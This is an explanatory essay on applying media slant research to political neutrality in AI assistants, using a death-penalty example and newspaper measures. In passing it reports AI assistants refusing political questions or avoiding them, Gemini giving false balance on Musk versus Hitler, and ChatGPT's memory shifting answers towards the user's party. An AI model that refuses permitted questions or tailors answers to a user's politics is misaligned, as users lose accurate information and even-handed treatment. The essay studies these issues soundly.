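# Measuring political neutrality in AI assistants with methods from media slant research

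## What media slant research measures, and why it is being applied to AI assistants

Media slant research, done mostly by economists and political scientists, measures how far news sources lean towards one political side. Researchers count the experts a newspaper cites or the phrases its reporters use, look up the politics of its readers, or ask people to judge its articles. Some now use the same methods on AI assistants. An assistant is the whole conversational product, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, including its instructions, search tools and memory, not just the language model behind it.

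### Party papers, independent papers and partisan outlets

For much of their history, American newspapers made no claim to neutrality. In *The Rise of the Fourth Estate*, Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin (2006) used old newspaper directories to find the declared allegiance of daily papers in the largest US cities. In 1870, 89% of the dailies that covered politics declared for a party, and 11% called themselves independent. By 1920 the independent share was 62%, or 40% without the papers listed as "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democrat". Party papers abused their opponents and also left them out of the news. Schudson (2001) writes in *The objectivity norm in American journalism* that, as late as the 1890s, an ordinary Republican paper would describe Republican rallies as "monster meetings" and often not cover Democratic rallies at all. Democratic papers did the reverse.

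Gentzkow and his co-authors explain the change mainly by economics. Paper and printing became cheaper, cities grew, and publishers with a mass readership to lose had more reason to supply reliable news. In their data, the independents' share of circulation rose fastest in the cities whose populations grew most. Schudson thinks profit might explain why journalists reported impartially, but not why they made impartiality a moral rule. He traces the rule to the occupation's need to unite its members and to train and control recruits. The rule required reporters to separate facts from values, report only the facts, and represent each leading side of a controversy fairly. Streckfuss points out in *Objectivity In Journalism* that journalists began to call their work "objective" only in the 1920s. They have argued ever since over what the word requires.

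Neutrality then dominated much of the news for several decades. In broadcasting, this was partly because the Fairness Doctrine, a federal regulation, required licensed stations to present contrasting views from 1949 to 1987. Cable television, talk radio and the internet brought openly partisan outlets back. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay by the political scientist Andrew Hall, uses this history to introduce the argument over AI, and adds that today's partisan outlets are still far from the propaganda of the 18th and 19th centuries.

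In 1870, newspapers openly declared their politics, so readers had little need for researchers to identify them. Measurement becomes useful once most sources claim to be independent and some of those claims are doubtful. Gentzkow and colleagues note that many nominally independent papers "revealed extreme political bias on occasion", so in addition to using the directories, they searched several hundred digitised newspapers for the word "slander", which party papers often used for unwelcome allegations. They divided its frequency by that of a neutral word, "January", to account for changes in the amount of text. "Slander" appeared about one-twelfth as often as "January" in the 1850s and one-thirtieth as often by the 1920s.

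### Slant and the point from which researchers count it

That ratio is a small example of an operational definition, which defines a term by a procedure so that two people who follow it get the same answer. Historians who disagree about whether the press became less "vituperative" can still agree on how often a word occurs in a given archive. But the procedure may miss part of what people meant by the original word, since an editor can smear an opponent without writing "slander". The archive that Gentzkow and his co-authors searched also consisted almost entirely of small-town papers, so the count is weak evidence about the big-city press. To support it, they did a close reading of how newspapers covered two national scandals fifty years apart, and found the same decline in invective.

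Slant is a measurable tendency of a text or source to resemble or favour one political side, relative to a stated reference point. The reference point is the position that a measure treats as the centre. Without one, a claim that a source leans left is incomplete, just as a hill's height is incomplete without stating whether it is measured from sea level or from the surrounding land.

Whether a source slants left or right depends on the reference point. Suppose a researcher places sources on a scale where 0 stands for the language of a typical Democrat in Congress and 100 for that of a typical Republican, and a newspaper scores 46. The paper slants slightly to the left of the scale's midpoint. But if the average American newspaper scores 42 and the researcher uses that as the reference point, the same articles slant slightly to the right.

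Neither of those reference points is the truth. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, built an index of this general type for 433 American daily newspapers by comparing their phrases with those of each party in Congress. They say at the outset that the index can compare newspapers with one another but not with "a benchmark of 'true' or 'unbiased' reporting". This is because the procedure doesn't involve checking facts. A newspaper could print false unemployment figures in neutral language and land in the middle of the scale, and one that reports accurately on a subject important to one party could land far from the middle.

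A newspaper's language can resemble that of liberals in Congress for reasons other than bias in the everyday sense. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's data, the *Chicago Defender*, a historically Black newspaper, scored more than 13 standard deviations from the average. Much of the score came from the phrase "African American", which strongly predicts that a speaker in Congress is a liberal but in the *Defender* mostly reflects whom the paper writes about. Gentzkow and Shapiro excluded the paper as an outlier.

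Researchers accept a relative measure because they have nothing better for many political questions. Whether the state should execute murderers, for example, depends on values as well as facts, so no reference work can settle it. *AI's Political Architecture* holds, as earlier researchers did for newspapers, that when contested issues have no ground truth, one can still compare answers to find out which lean further. This reasoning is sound for questions of value but not for questions that evidence can settle, where an answer with a slant score of zero can still be inaccurate.

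### Four kinds of evidence

Slant measures differ mainly in what the researcher looks at.

Researchers can measure slant by the sources an outlet cites. They identify which think tanks and other groups each party's legislators tend to cite, then count how often the outlet mentions the same groups. Groseclose and Milyo introduced this method in 2005 and applied it to 20 outlets. Researchers can also measure slant by wording, counting how often the news uses phrases that legislators of one party use much more often than those of the other. The audience method scores each outlet's political leaning without analyzing its text, often using the party of the people who read or share it. For readers' ratings, researchers show people a text without saying who produced it and ask whether it leans, and which way.

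The methods use different evidence, so they can disagree about the same source, and agreement between two of them gives each some support. Gentzkow and Shapiro found their phrase index consistent with readers' opinions of where several large newspapers stood, but they could check only the few papers for which such opinions existed.

### How an assistant produces an answer

An AI assistant composes its answer after the question arrives, whereas a newspaper article is written before anyone reads it. Several things shape that answer, starting with the language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue a passage one fragment at a time. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments, and the software normally picks among them partly by chance, which is one reason the same question can get different answers. Before release, the developer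 trains the model further to give answers the company considers good.

The product then adds material that the user may never see. The company's written instructions, which may cover how to handle politics, go in before the question. If the assistant searches the web, the pages it finds are added too, so an answer about a Senate race depends partly on the search results at the time. Through its memory feature, ChatGPT also draws on a user's earlier conversations, even if the user never asked it to remember anything, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a study by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. Even with memory switched off, a model can often see the user's full name, approximate location and some data on past use.

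Slant can enter at any of these stages. A developer might train an even-handed model and then give it lopsided instructions, or the search tool might favour outlets of one political leaning. The Princeton researchers object that many tests miss this because the testers send questions to the model through a programming interface instead of using the product that the public uses.

The larger difference from a newspaper is that an assistant has no fixed edition. Gentzkow and Shapiro could search databases for a year of newspaper articles, which were the same for every subscriber. No comparable archive exists of an assistant's answers in 2026. Researchers have to prompt the assistant to produce the text, and what they get depends on the question and on who asks. A slant score therefore describes an assistant's answers to certain questions from certain people, and a different list of questions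 could produce a different score.

Political slant in an AI assistant can be measured with an audit, a planned test that puts chosen questions to the assistant and scores the answers by a stated rule. In one such audit, the Princeton study, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races let a browser extension submit a set of political questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. This took place in the last four days before the midterm elections of November 2026. The extension submitted every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models from different companies then rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side). Neither model was given the memory setting.

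The repetition matters because an assistant's answers to the same question differ even when nothing else has changed. The researchers compared two answers that the same person received with memory off to measure how much variation chance alone produces, so that they could separate it from any effect of memory. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The figures are preliminary and the shift is small, but a printed newspaper could not have produced it, because a Democrat and a Republican who buy the same paper get the same front page.

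### Why neutrality is now in demand

Researchers are applying media slant methods to AI assistants partly because many people use these assistants. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found that 49% of US adults use chatbots and 13% get news from them. Estimates of use for election information depend heavily on the question asked. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% of adults told the Pew Research Center in October 2026 that they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. The Center for Information Technology Policy cites alongside it a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, in which 40% had used AI for election-related information. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56% of adults said they never use chatbots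 to inform themselves about politics, which leaves more than four in ten who might do so at least occasionally. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May 2026 poll in which 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. Respondents may also not count the AI summaries above search results, which 60% of adults say they read.

Governments are also applying pressure. The Trump administration has campaigned against what it calls "woke AI", including through an executive order on neutral AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published studies of political bias in their own models. There is still no agreement on what would satisfy the demand for neutrality.

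### A question about the death penalty

The example from here on is an invented assistant that is asked, "Should the United States abolish the death penalty or retain it?" Hall and two fellow political scientists, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, put this question to several companies' models and asked Americans to rate the answers. The raters saw a fairly strong slant to the left in the answer from Qwen, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, and a slant to the right in the one from Amazon's Nova. They rated an answer from Google's Gemini as neutral.

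Suppose the invented assistant gives three arguments for abolition and two for retention, cites a civil liberties group and a victims' organisation, links to one newspaper story, and declines to take a side. A researcher who studies sources would start with the two groups, while one who uses audience scores would ignore them and look up the newspaper. Raters would read the whole answer, and might well disagree about whether the extra argument for abolition makes it slanted or whether the two arguments for retention were simply better. The next day, another user asks the same question, and the assistant gives two arguments on each side and cites nobody.

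Counting partisan phrases works less well for questions about the death penalty than for questions about the federal tax on the property of people who have died. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty mostly call it by the same name. But most defenders of the tax call it the "estate tax" and many opponents call it the "death tax", so an assistant asked whether Congress should repeal it has to choose what to call it.

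## Deciding what neutrality should require: the journalists' debate over objectivity

To test whether an assistant answers the death penalty question neutrally, we first have to decide what counts as neutral. The assistant could give both sides equal space, report only what researchers have established, or decline to discuss the subject. Journalists have argued over these options for about a century, usually under the name "objectivity", and many of the rules now proposed for AI systems resemble ones that newsrooms and broadcasters have already tried.

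### Objectivity as a method

The early advocates of objectivity in journalism applied it to a reporter's methods, though people often picture an objective reporter as someone without opinions. According to Streckfuss, these advocates started in the 1920s from the realisation that people could not be objective, and they borrowed the discipline of science to compensate. Tom Rosenstiel, who wrote the textbook *The Elements of Journalism* with Bill Kovach, summarises the argument: "Their methods of reporting had to be objective because they never could be." The best known of the early advocates was Walter Lippmann, an American journalist and political thinker, who asked reporters to investigate the facts as impartially as they could and to look for evidence against their own hypotheses.

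A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of the *New York Times*, quotes that line in defending the norm, which he prefers to call "independence". *Journalism's Essential Value* (Sulzberger, 2023) describes a procedure in which reporters confirm information with several sources, let people accused of wrongdoing respond, and correct their errors openly. He gives the example of an aid convoy that burned at the Venezuelan border. Many world leaders blamed the government of Nicolás Maduro, which had blocked the convoy. *Times* reporters studied video of the fire and concluded that an anti-government protester had most likely started it with a stray Molotov cocktail. A reporter who despised Maduro could have followed the same steps and reached the same conclusion.

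Martin Baron, who edited the *Washington Post* from 2013 to 2021, also defends the method. *The Case for Objective, Investigative, and Local Journalism* (Baron, 2024) compares reporters with judges and doctors, whom the public expects to weigh evidence without prejudice. Baron denies that objectivity means neutrality or giving all assertions equal weight. But the comparison with judges is imperfect, because courts have written rules of evidence and higher courts to enforce them, while American journalism has no enforceable professional standards, as *Beyond Objectivity* (Downie and Heyward, 2023) points out.

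If objectivity is a method, auditors should judge an assistant by how it handles a claim before stating it. They don't have to show that the language model is free of political leanings, which would be very hard. But they mostly see finished answers and can't watch the work behind them, so they have to translate the method into properties that a reader can find in a text.

### Westerståhl's four parts

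In 1983 the Swedish political scientist Jörgen Westerståhl divided objectivity in news reports into components, using the rules that governed the Swedish Broadcasting Corporation. In his scheme, as summarised in *Between harm and sensationalism*, a study of Danish court reporters (Wittchen, 2023), objectivity consists of factuality, which covers truth and relevance, and impartiality, which covers balance and neutral presentation. Westerståhl reported on eight large studies that had measured these components in news coverage. Sweden's broadcasting regulator also rules on factuality and impartiality, and *I allmänhetens intresse* (Muhsin and Jeppsson, 2022) analyses its decisions as expressions of the same ideal.

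To check the truth of the invented assistant's answer on the death penalty, a reader looks up each factual statement, such as how many states still execute people. To check relevance, the reader considers whether the chosen facts bear on abolition and whether an important one is missing. To check balance, the reader compares how fully and how well the answer presents each side. To check neutral presentation, the reader looks at the language. An assistant that wrote "state killing" in one answer and "justice for victims" in another would fail both times, first by favoring abolition and then by favoring the death penalty.

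An answer can satisfy one part of the scheme and fail another. If all its sentences are true but concern only wrongful convictions, it is truthful but unbalanced. An answer that makes one false claim for each side is balanced, even though it is untruthful. Slant measures don't check facts, so they cover only the impartiality half of the scheme.

Relevance is the hardest of the four to check. A tabloid reporter who live-blogged a murder trial told Wittchen that it was not up to him to decide what was important. He published what he saw and let his readers decide. A live blog has room for that, but an assistant writing 200 words about the death penalty must choose among dozens of arguments, and the choice may matter more than the phrasing. Westerståhl concluded that the criteria he had tested needed an additional theory to deal with the significance of different news items.

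### Objectivity as a ritual, and as a claim to have no viewpoint

The sociologist Gaye Tuchman watched newspaper journalists at work and concluded that much of what they called objectivity served to protect them. In *A objectividade como ritual estratégico*, the Portuguese edition of her "Objectivity as Strategic Ritual", Tuchman (1972) defines a ritual as a routine procedure with little or only tangential relevance to its intended purpose, such as the 19th-century practice of bleeding patients to cure fever.

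She illustrates the newsroom version with a senator who claims that the United States has fallen behind the Soviet Union in developing a missile. Call this claim A. The reporter can't verify A before the deadline, and perhaps never will, but "the senator said A" is a fact even if A is false, so the reporter prints it. To avoid being accused of favouring the senator's party, the reporter then calls the secretary of defence, who belongs to the other party and says B. The newspaper prints both statements and calls the story objective, although readers still don't know whether A is true.

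Quotation marks can also hide the reporter's own opinion. Tuchman describes a reporter covering a delegation that had asked a federal prosecutor to act over the killing of Black students in Orangeburg, South Carolina. The reporter questioned a priest from the group until the priest called the prosecutor's behaviour rude. He later explained that he had wanted the quotation so he wouldn't have to call the prosecutor rude himself.

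Sulzberger concedes part of this. He writes that quoting every side was a quick way to signal fairness on deadline, and he condemns a "pantomime of fairness". But he argues that the ritual misapplies the method, which requires reporters to find out whether the senator is right. This fairly defends the ideal, but Tuchman was describing what reporters did under deadlines and the threat of libel suits, and those pressures remain.

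Her criticism applies more strongly to AI systems. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) notes that journalists learn to appear objective by citing sources, writing impersonal sentences and choosing neutral words. A language model can do all of this without having checked anything. The sentence "Supporters argue that executions deter murder, while opponents argue that they do not" has the same problem as the missile story, but it will pass a test that looks only at tone and symmetry.

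The press critic Jay Rosen objects to journalists presenting themselves as having no viewpoint, which he calls the "view from nowhere". In a passage that Gruber (2011) reproduces, he describes it as a bid for trust that advertises the journalist's "viewlessness", often by placing the journalist between two extremes and calling that position impartial. He says journalists also use it to defend themselves against predictable charges of partisan bias and to claim more authority than people who admit where they stand. Rosen would rather have journalists disclose their starting points. An assistant that opens with "As an AI, I have no political opinions" makes the same bid for trust, although its developer has trained it to prefer some answers over others.

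Baron replies that Lippmann assumed reporters were as biased as anyone else, so using a method designed to correct for bias doesn't require them to pretend they have none. Sulzberger adds that journalists who announce their convictions can become falsely confident in them. In AI research, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which biased models influenced people's political decisions even when those people knew about the bias. A label that reads "this assistant leans left" may therefore be honest without protecting users much, though it can still help them choose between products.

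### Who decides what counts as neutral

Leonard Downie, who edited the *Washington Post* before Baron, and Andrew Heyward, a former president of CBS News, think newsrooms should give up objectivity as a standard. They interviewed more than 75 news leaders, journalists and other experts. Kathleen Carroll, a former executive editor of the Associated Press, asked, "It's objective by whose standards?" Many of the interviewees said that white men had set the standard and had mistaken their own outlook for the neutral one.

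Wesley Lowery, a Pulitzer Prize-winning reporter, had made this case in the *New York Times* in 2020. He wrote that mostly white reporters and editors had decided what counted as objective truth, and had adjusted it to avoid offending white readers. He told Downie and Heyward that he endorses objectivity "as properly defined" but objects to what newsrooms do in its name.

Sulzberger accepts the history but disputes the conclusion. In his view, all-white newsrooms failed to live up to the principle of independence, and the solution is for a wider range of reporters to use the same method. Lowery's essay in the Columbia Journalism Review, *A Test of the News*, had appeared shortly before Sulzberger's. Lowery quotes Lippmann, whom defenders of objectivity cite as an authority. Lippmann doubted that the press would reform itself, because the people in control had too much at stake.

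The two camps disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Downie (2023), in *Newsrooms that move beyond ‘objectivity’ can build trust*, says he never understood what the word meant, and that his goals as an editor were accuracy, fairness, nonpartisanship, accountability and the pursuit of truth. He took nonpartisanship so seriously that he stopped voting. Few defenders of objectivity would remove anything from his list. The camps still disagree about whether people who share a background can notice where their own method goes wrong. *Beyond Objectivity* reports many editors' opinions on this but doesn't measure coverage before and after a newsroom became more diverse, so it can't settle the question. The same question applies to the people who write an AI assistant's instructions and those who rate its answers. If nearly all of them support abolition, an answer that favours abolition may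 look neutral to them.

The political scientist Daniel Hallin offered a more general account in *The Uncensored War* (1986), a study of American media coverage of Vietnam. He divided political subjects into three spheres. Journalists treat values in the sphere of consensus as shared and feel free to endorse them. They give balanced coverage to the sphere of legitimate controversy, which contains disputes between established parties and candidates. They ignore or condemn views in the sphere of deviance, which are views they think respectable people reject. Reporters who balance Democrats against Republicans have therefore already made a judgment about which views to exclude.

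The boundaries of legitimate controversy move. Hallin found that critics of the Vietnam War received more respectful coverage as political leaders in Washington became divided over it. Their position had entered legitimate controversy because powerful people now held it, whether or not the critics' arguments had improved.

The list of settled and open questions in Sulzberger's essay fits Hallin's scheme well. He treats it as settled that racism is wrong, that women deserve equal rights and that people should not be tortured. He considers it open whether race should be a factor in college admissions and when abortion should be allowed. When a question is seriously contested in politics, he wants journalists to err towards treating it as open. This rule is workable, but it makes whether a view gets a hearing depend on how much political support it has, which is what Hallin observed. Sulzberger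 also admits that newsrooms have closed questions too early. His examples include the belief that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and the quick dismissal of the theory that COVID came from a laboratory.

### False balance

Journalists can also keep a question open for too long, which produces false balance, the equal treatment of positions with unequal evidence. The standard example is climate change, and the best-known measurement is *Balance as Bias* (2004) by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff. They analysed 636 articles about global warming that the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* published between 1988 and 2002. In 53% of the articles, reporters gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural variation explains it. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution.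 The balanced articles gave readers a wrong impression of what climate scientists thought, even though each one might have passed a test of impartiality.

Sulzberger agrees that news organisations made this mistake, but he says that critics who still complain of it are addressing a past problem. He has a point on climate, since a follow-up study by Maxwell Boykoff found that balanced accounts had become much rarer in American newspapers by 2006. Sulzberger worries more that activists now use the charge of "both-sidesism" to close debates that are still open. They can do so because anyone who makes the charge is already assuming which side has the evidence.

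AI developers have repeated journalism's error of false balance. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had done more harm to society. *AI's Political Architecture* recounts that Gemini replied that both were bad and that each person had to decide. Google quickly fixed that answer. Fisher and her co-authors warn that the quality of available information may differ between political viewpoints, so a developer who insists on equal representation may have to include worse sources for one side.

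### Two attempts to write the norm as a rule

Broadcasters have had to turn these principles into enforceable rules. The BBC has a duty of "due impartiality". Its editorial guidelines explain "due" as adequate and appropriate to the output, given the subject, the type of content and what the audience is likely to expect. The duty does not require equal time for every view, or neutrality about basic democratic principles such as the right to vote. In 2018 the BBC told its journalists that they did not need to include people who deny climate change to be impartial.

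The word "due" lets the BBC avoid false balance, but it makes the rule a weaker operational definition, because two editors can apply it to the same programme and reach different results. Danish press rules are easier to apply in one narrow setting. Wittchen quotes their instruction that court reporters aim at a "qualitatively equal representation" of the prosecution and the defence. The law defines the two sides in a trial and who speaks for them. The death penalty debate has no such fixed sides, since some people want a moratorium and others would keep executions only for terrorism.

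The American Fairness Doctrine required stations to cover controversial political issues and to present contrasting views on them. The government justified this by the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, which meant competition alone could not guarantee that the public had access to all the relevant arguments. When the Federal Communications Commission repealed the doctrine, it argued in part that new technology had ended the scarcity.

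Critics said that the duty to present contrasting views undermined the duty to cover controversy. If a station aired one view on a contentious subject, it might have to give time to everyone who disagreed, so the safest course was to avoid the subject. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that many people believe this, but gives no count of the programmes that stations dropped. The incentive is still plausible, because listeners can complain when a station airs an attack on their party without a reply, but are unlikely to notice a debate that it never scheduled.

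An assistant can avoid controversy in the same way by declining to discuss the death penalty. Its refusal contains no partisan phrases and cites no advocacy groups, so many slant measures would detect no bias. Fisher and her co-authors treat refusal as fair, safe and easy to understand, but useless to the person asking. They note that it can also do harm, for example by keeping members of a minority from learning their rights. If an assistant refuses more often for one side than the other, the refusals are themselves a bias. Any definition of neutrality for an assistant therefore needs a duty to answer, comparable to the duty to cover controversy.

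### Why full neutrality is out of reach

Fisher and her co-authors define political neutrality as not favoring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that nobody can fully achieve it. Some of their reasons are philosophical. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some political views reject. A position halfway between left and right is itself a political position. Doing nothing tends to favor whichever side is already stronger. An observer also cannot confirm that someone has been neutral, because an action's consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.

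The rest of the argument concerns the technology. People with political views wrote the text a model learns from and judged its answers during training. A model also picks its words partly by chance, so it could be neutral on average and still give a particular user a slanted answer.

The observation that the centre is also a position seems unanswerable. The point about inaction is weaker for an assistant that gives both cases in full, since describing a dispute is different from ignoring it. Fisher and her co-authors concede that some narrower forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind them. They cite the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it.

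Four of these apply to a single answer. The assistant can refuse, or it can avoid the question by saying something related. For example, if a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, it might give the ages of schoolchildren. Avoiding the question can still mislead users. If the assistant gives the current share instead, they may take it as a recommendation. The assistant can also present all reasonable viewpoints, which informs people best but produces long answers and requires someone to decide which viewpoints are reasonable. Finally, it can take a position and label it as biased.

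Three more apply to a system's behaviour as a whole. Under "uniform neutrality", the assistant treats users and comparable topics alike, whatever the user's identity or location. Under "reflective neutrality", which is close to the opposite, the assistant mirrors each user's own politics. This hardly seems neutral, since an assistant that praises abolition to one person and condemns it to another takes a side with each of them. The third is for developers to publish a system's known leanings. The last of the eight depends on the market, where people could choose among many assistants with different biases, as they do with newspapers. Fisher and her co-authors say that this variety does not yet exist, because most models lean liberal.

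They also tested several models from 2024 and early 2025, after deciding which kind of response they wanted for each type of question. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers to questions of political opinion. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21%. These models are now out of date, and the scoring was rough because GPT-4o labelled the answers, including its own, and human checkers agreed with only 75% of a sample of its labels.

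The researchers wanted direct answers to 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a range of viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question another 16.7%. Whether that was a fault depends on where human rights belong in Hallin's scheme. The researchers placed them in the sphere of consensus, while Claude often answered as though they were in the sphere of legitimate controversy. The death penalty shows how hard the line is to draw, since many abolitionists rely on the Declaration's right to life.

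### Five candidate requirements

The debate yields five requirements that someone could reasonably set for an assistant. Developers' own tests combine several of them, and other researchers have proposed different standards, such as similar levels of approval from people on opposing sides.

| Requirement | What it means for the death penalty answer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate on facts | Every checkable claim is correct, including claims that the answer attributes to supporters or opponents | Corrections may cost one side more than the other |
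| No stated opinion on value disputes | The assistant recommends neither abolition nor retention | It can still steer the user through what it selects |
| Both sides given | Each side's main arguments appear in a form its supporters would accept | Someone must decide which positions count as sides |
| Fair wording | The answer uses terms that both sides accept | Some subjects, such as the estate tax, have no shared term |
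| Equal treatment of users | A Republican in Texas and a Democrat in Oregon get equivalent answers | It limits personalisation that users may want |

The *Times* offers a precedent for fair wording. Sulzberger says the paper generally avoids "pro-life" and "pro-choice" and describes people as for or against abortion rights. It prefers everyday language to terms that campaigners have tested on audiences. This helps with many subjects but not all. For example, the paper usually calls a Palestinian who carries out an attack in Israel a "militant", which draws complaints both from readers who prefer "terrorist" and from those who prefer "freedom fighter".

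The requirements can conflict. The invented assistant gave three arguments for abolition and two for retention. Suppose the third argument for abolition was that courts have exonerated people on death row, which is true and relevant. A developer who wants equal numbers could delete it, and the answer would lose an important fact. Or the developer could add a third argument for retention, perhaps that executions save money. But American studies have generally found that capital cases cost more than cases in which prosecutors seek life imprisonment, so adding that argument would make the answer inaccurate.

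The better solution is for "both sides given" to measure how well an answer makes each side's case, rather than how many arguments it includes. Many supporters of the death penalty believe that some murderers deserve to die, and for them this moral argument outweighs any number of practical ones. An answer that explains it well may treat their side more fairly than one that adds two weak claims about costs. Where making each case well conflicts with accuracy, accuracy should come first. The drawback is that the quality of arguments is harder to score than their number.

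Whether the assistant should present sides at all depends on the kind of question. The historian Michael Schudson, quoted in Zampa's *Objectivity in Newsmaking* (2016), describes facts as claims about the world that are "open to independent validation", and values as preferences about what the world should be. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to limit its definition of neutrality to questions such as whether to support carbon taxes, excluding those such as whether climate change is occurring.

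"Should the United States abolish the death penalty?" is a question of value, although facts bear on it, so the assistant should set out the arguments without recommending a side. "Has an American court ever exonerated someone on death row?" has a settled answer. The assistant should say yes, even though the fact is more useful to abolitionists, and should not create false balance by adding that opinions differ.

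The question "Does the death penalty deter murder?" needs another rule, because it is a factual question that researchers have not settled. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed decades of studies and concluded that they did not show whether capital punishment raises murder rates, lowers them or has no effect. An accurate assistant would report that conclusion. If it wrote only that supporters say yes and opponents say no, it would leave out what researchers do and don't know, much as the newspaper did with the missile.

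Sorting questions into these kinds takes judgment, and people will dispute the results. Fisher and her co-authors give "Is climate change caused by human activity?" as an example of a question that a fixed decision tree may handle badly, because people interpret the tree's steps differently. *AI's Political Architecture* calls it "enormously difficult" to decide when evidence is settled, and asks companies to document when their models default to neutrality and when they assert a conclusion. Testers should likewise record the date and the evidence for each question they mark as settled, so that someone else can reopen it. If a tester in 2020 had marked the claim that COVID came from a laboratory as settled and false, an assistant that called the question open would have lost points for an answer that now looks right.

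## Choosing the reference point that counts as the political centre

A slant score measures how far an answer lies from a chosen centre, so two people who agree on what neutrality requires can still disagree about whether an assistant is neutral if they choose different centres. Researchers have used the middle legislator, the middle voter, the midpoint between two parties and the average news outlet. Some have instead compared answers with the evidence or, in studies of summaries, with the original article.

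### One score and six centres

Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobbying group, rates the voting records of US legislators from 0 to 100, with 100 the most liberal. *A Measure of Media Bias* (Groseclose and Milyo, 2005) placed news outlets on this scale by comparing the groups they cite with the groups that members of Congress cite. Suppose an AI assistant's answers score 45 by the same method.

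In *The Liberal Media*, the economist Robert Barro (2004) described an early version of the study, in which the median member of the House of Representatives scored 39. He called this "a reasonable measure of a centrist position". An answer that scores 45 is to the left of that centre but to the right of the one in the published version, which is 50.1. However, the two versions seem to use different scales, since Senator Edward Kennedy scores 80 in the first and 88.8 in the second. A fair comparison needs centres from a single version, and the published one contains several.

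| Reference point | ADA score | An answer scoring 45 is |
|---|---|---|
| Median House member, 1995–99 | 40.6 | 4.4 points to the left |
| Average voter as Groseclose and Milyo estimate it, 1995–99 | 50.1 | 5.1 points to the right |
| Midpoint between the average Democrat and the average Republican in Congress, 1993–99 | 50.2 | 5.2 points to the right |
| Average voter, 1975–94 | 54.0 | 9.0 points to the right |
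| Median senator, weighted by state population, 1995–99 | 58.2 | 13.2 points to the right |
| Average of the 20 news outlets in the study | 62.6 | 17.6 points to the right |

Even within one chamber, the choice between median and mean can change whether an answer counts as left or right of centre. The House median for 1995–99 was 40.6 and the mean was 50.2, so an answer scoring between the two is left of one and right of the other. They differ because few members of Congress had moderate voting records. In 1999, only three of the 100 senators scored between 33 and 67. When most members score near the ends of the scale, the median member belongs to the majority party, and an election that changes a few seats can move the median a long way. Groseclose and Milyo used means for this reason.

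### Legislators, voters, parties and outlets

Legislators are a convenient reference point for the centre because their votes are public and anyone can repeat the calculation. But they don't represent voters exactly. Washington, D.C., which is very liberal, has no voting members of Congress. Small states have more senators per person than large ones, and district boundaries can favour a party. In 2000 Al Gore won 50.2% of the two-party vote outside Washington, but 49.0% in the median House district.

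To estimate voters' views from legislators' scores, Groseclose and Milyo added imaginary members for Washington, D.C., gave each the highest score in the chamber, and weighted senators by the population of their states. This gave 50.1. They also estimated the score of a legislator whose district votes exactly as the whole country does, and got a fairly close figure of 48.4. Both figures still depend on legislators' votes as a guide to what the public thinks.

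The middle voter is the easiest centre to defend in a democracy, since news outlets and assistants exist to serve the public and not Congress. But the media partly shape the public's views. Groseclose tried to deal with this in a later book, *Left Turn*, by considering what voters would think if the media did not lean left. *Remarks on Groseclose's Left Turn* objects that his model treats the media as the only source of bias and ignores other political actors. AI assistants could create the same problem. If they gradually shift users' opinions towards their own slant, an audit that uses current opinion as the centre will record less and less slant, even if the answers stay the same.

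The midpoint between the two parties' average scores is simple to explain and does not depend on who won the last election, but either party can move it by becoming more extreme. If the average Republican score had fallen from 16.1 to 6.1 while the Democratic average stayed the same, the midpoint would have dropped from 50.2 to 45.2. An answer scoring 48 would then have moved from slightly right of centre to slightly left, even though its wording was unchanged.

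The average outlet is a useful centre for checking whether an assistant differs from the news people already get, but a poor one for judging the press as a whole, because if every outlet moves left, the average does too. An answer scoring 56 would be to the right of the average outlet in Groseclose and Milyo's study and to the left of their average voter. Balanced approval measures whether people on opposing sides approve of the answer, so it doesn't require choosing a point on a scale, though someone must still choose the sides.

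### Newspapers and voters on the same scale

Groseclose and Milyo had to infer the public's position from Congress. *The Balanced US Press* (Puglisi and Snyder, 2015) compares newspapers with voters directly. In many US states, citizens vote on proposed laws, and newspapers publish recommendations on how to vote. In 2012, for example, 52% of California's voters rejected Proposition 34, which would have replaced the death penalty with life imprisonment without parole. A newspaper that endorsed the proposition was therefore to the left of the state's median voter on that question.

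An endorsement reveals less when the newspaper agrees with a large majority. If 70% of voters had chosen to keep the death penalty, a newspaper on the same side could have been more conservative than the median voter or more liberal. The main measure therefore uses only the cases in which a newspaper backed the losing side. If C is the number of times it lost on the conservative side and L the number of times it lost on the liberal side, its score is

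(C − L) / (C + L)

The score runs from −1, if a newspaper disagreed with voters only in the liberal direction, to +1, if it disagreed only in the conservative direction. A newspaper with seven conservative disagreements and five liberal ones scores (7 − 5)/12, or about 0.17. Puglisi and Snyder decided which side of a proposition was conservative by looking at which side business associations, labour unions and other interest groups had taken.

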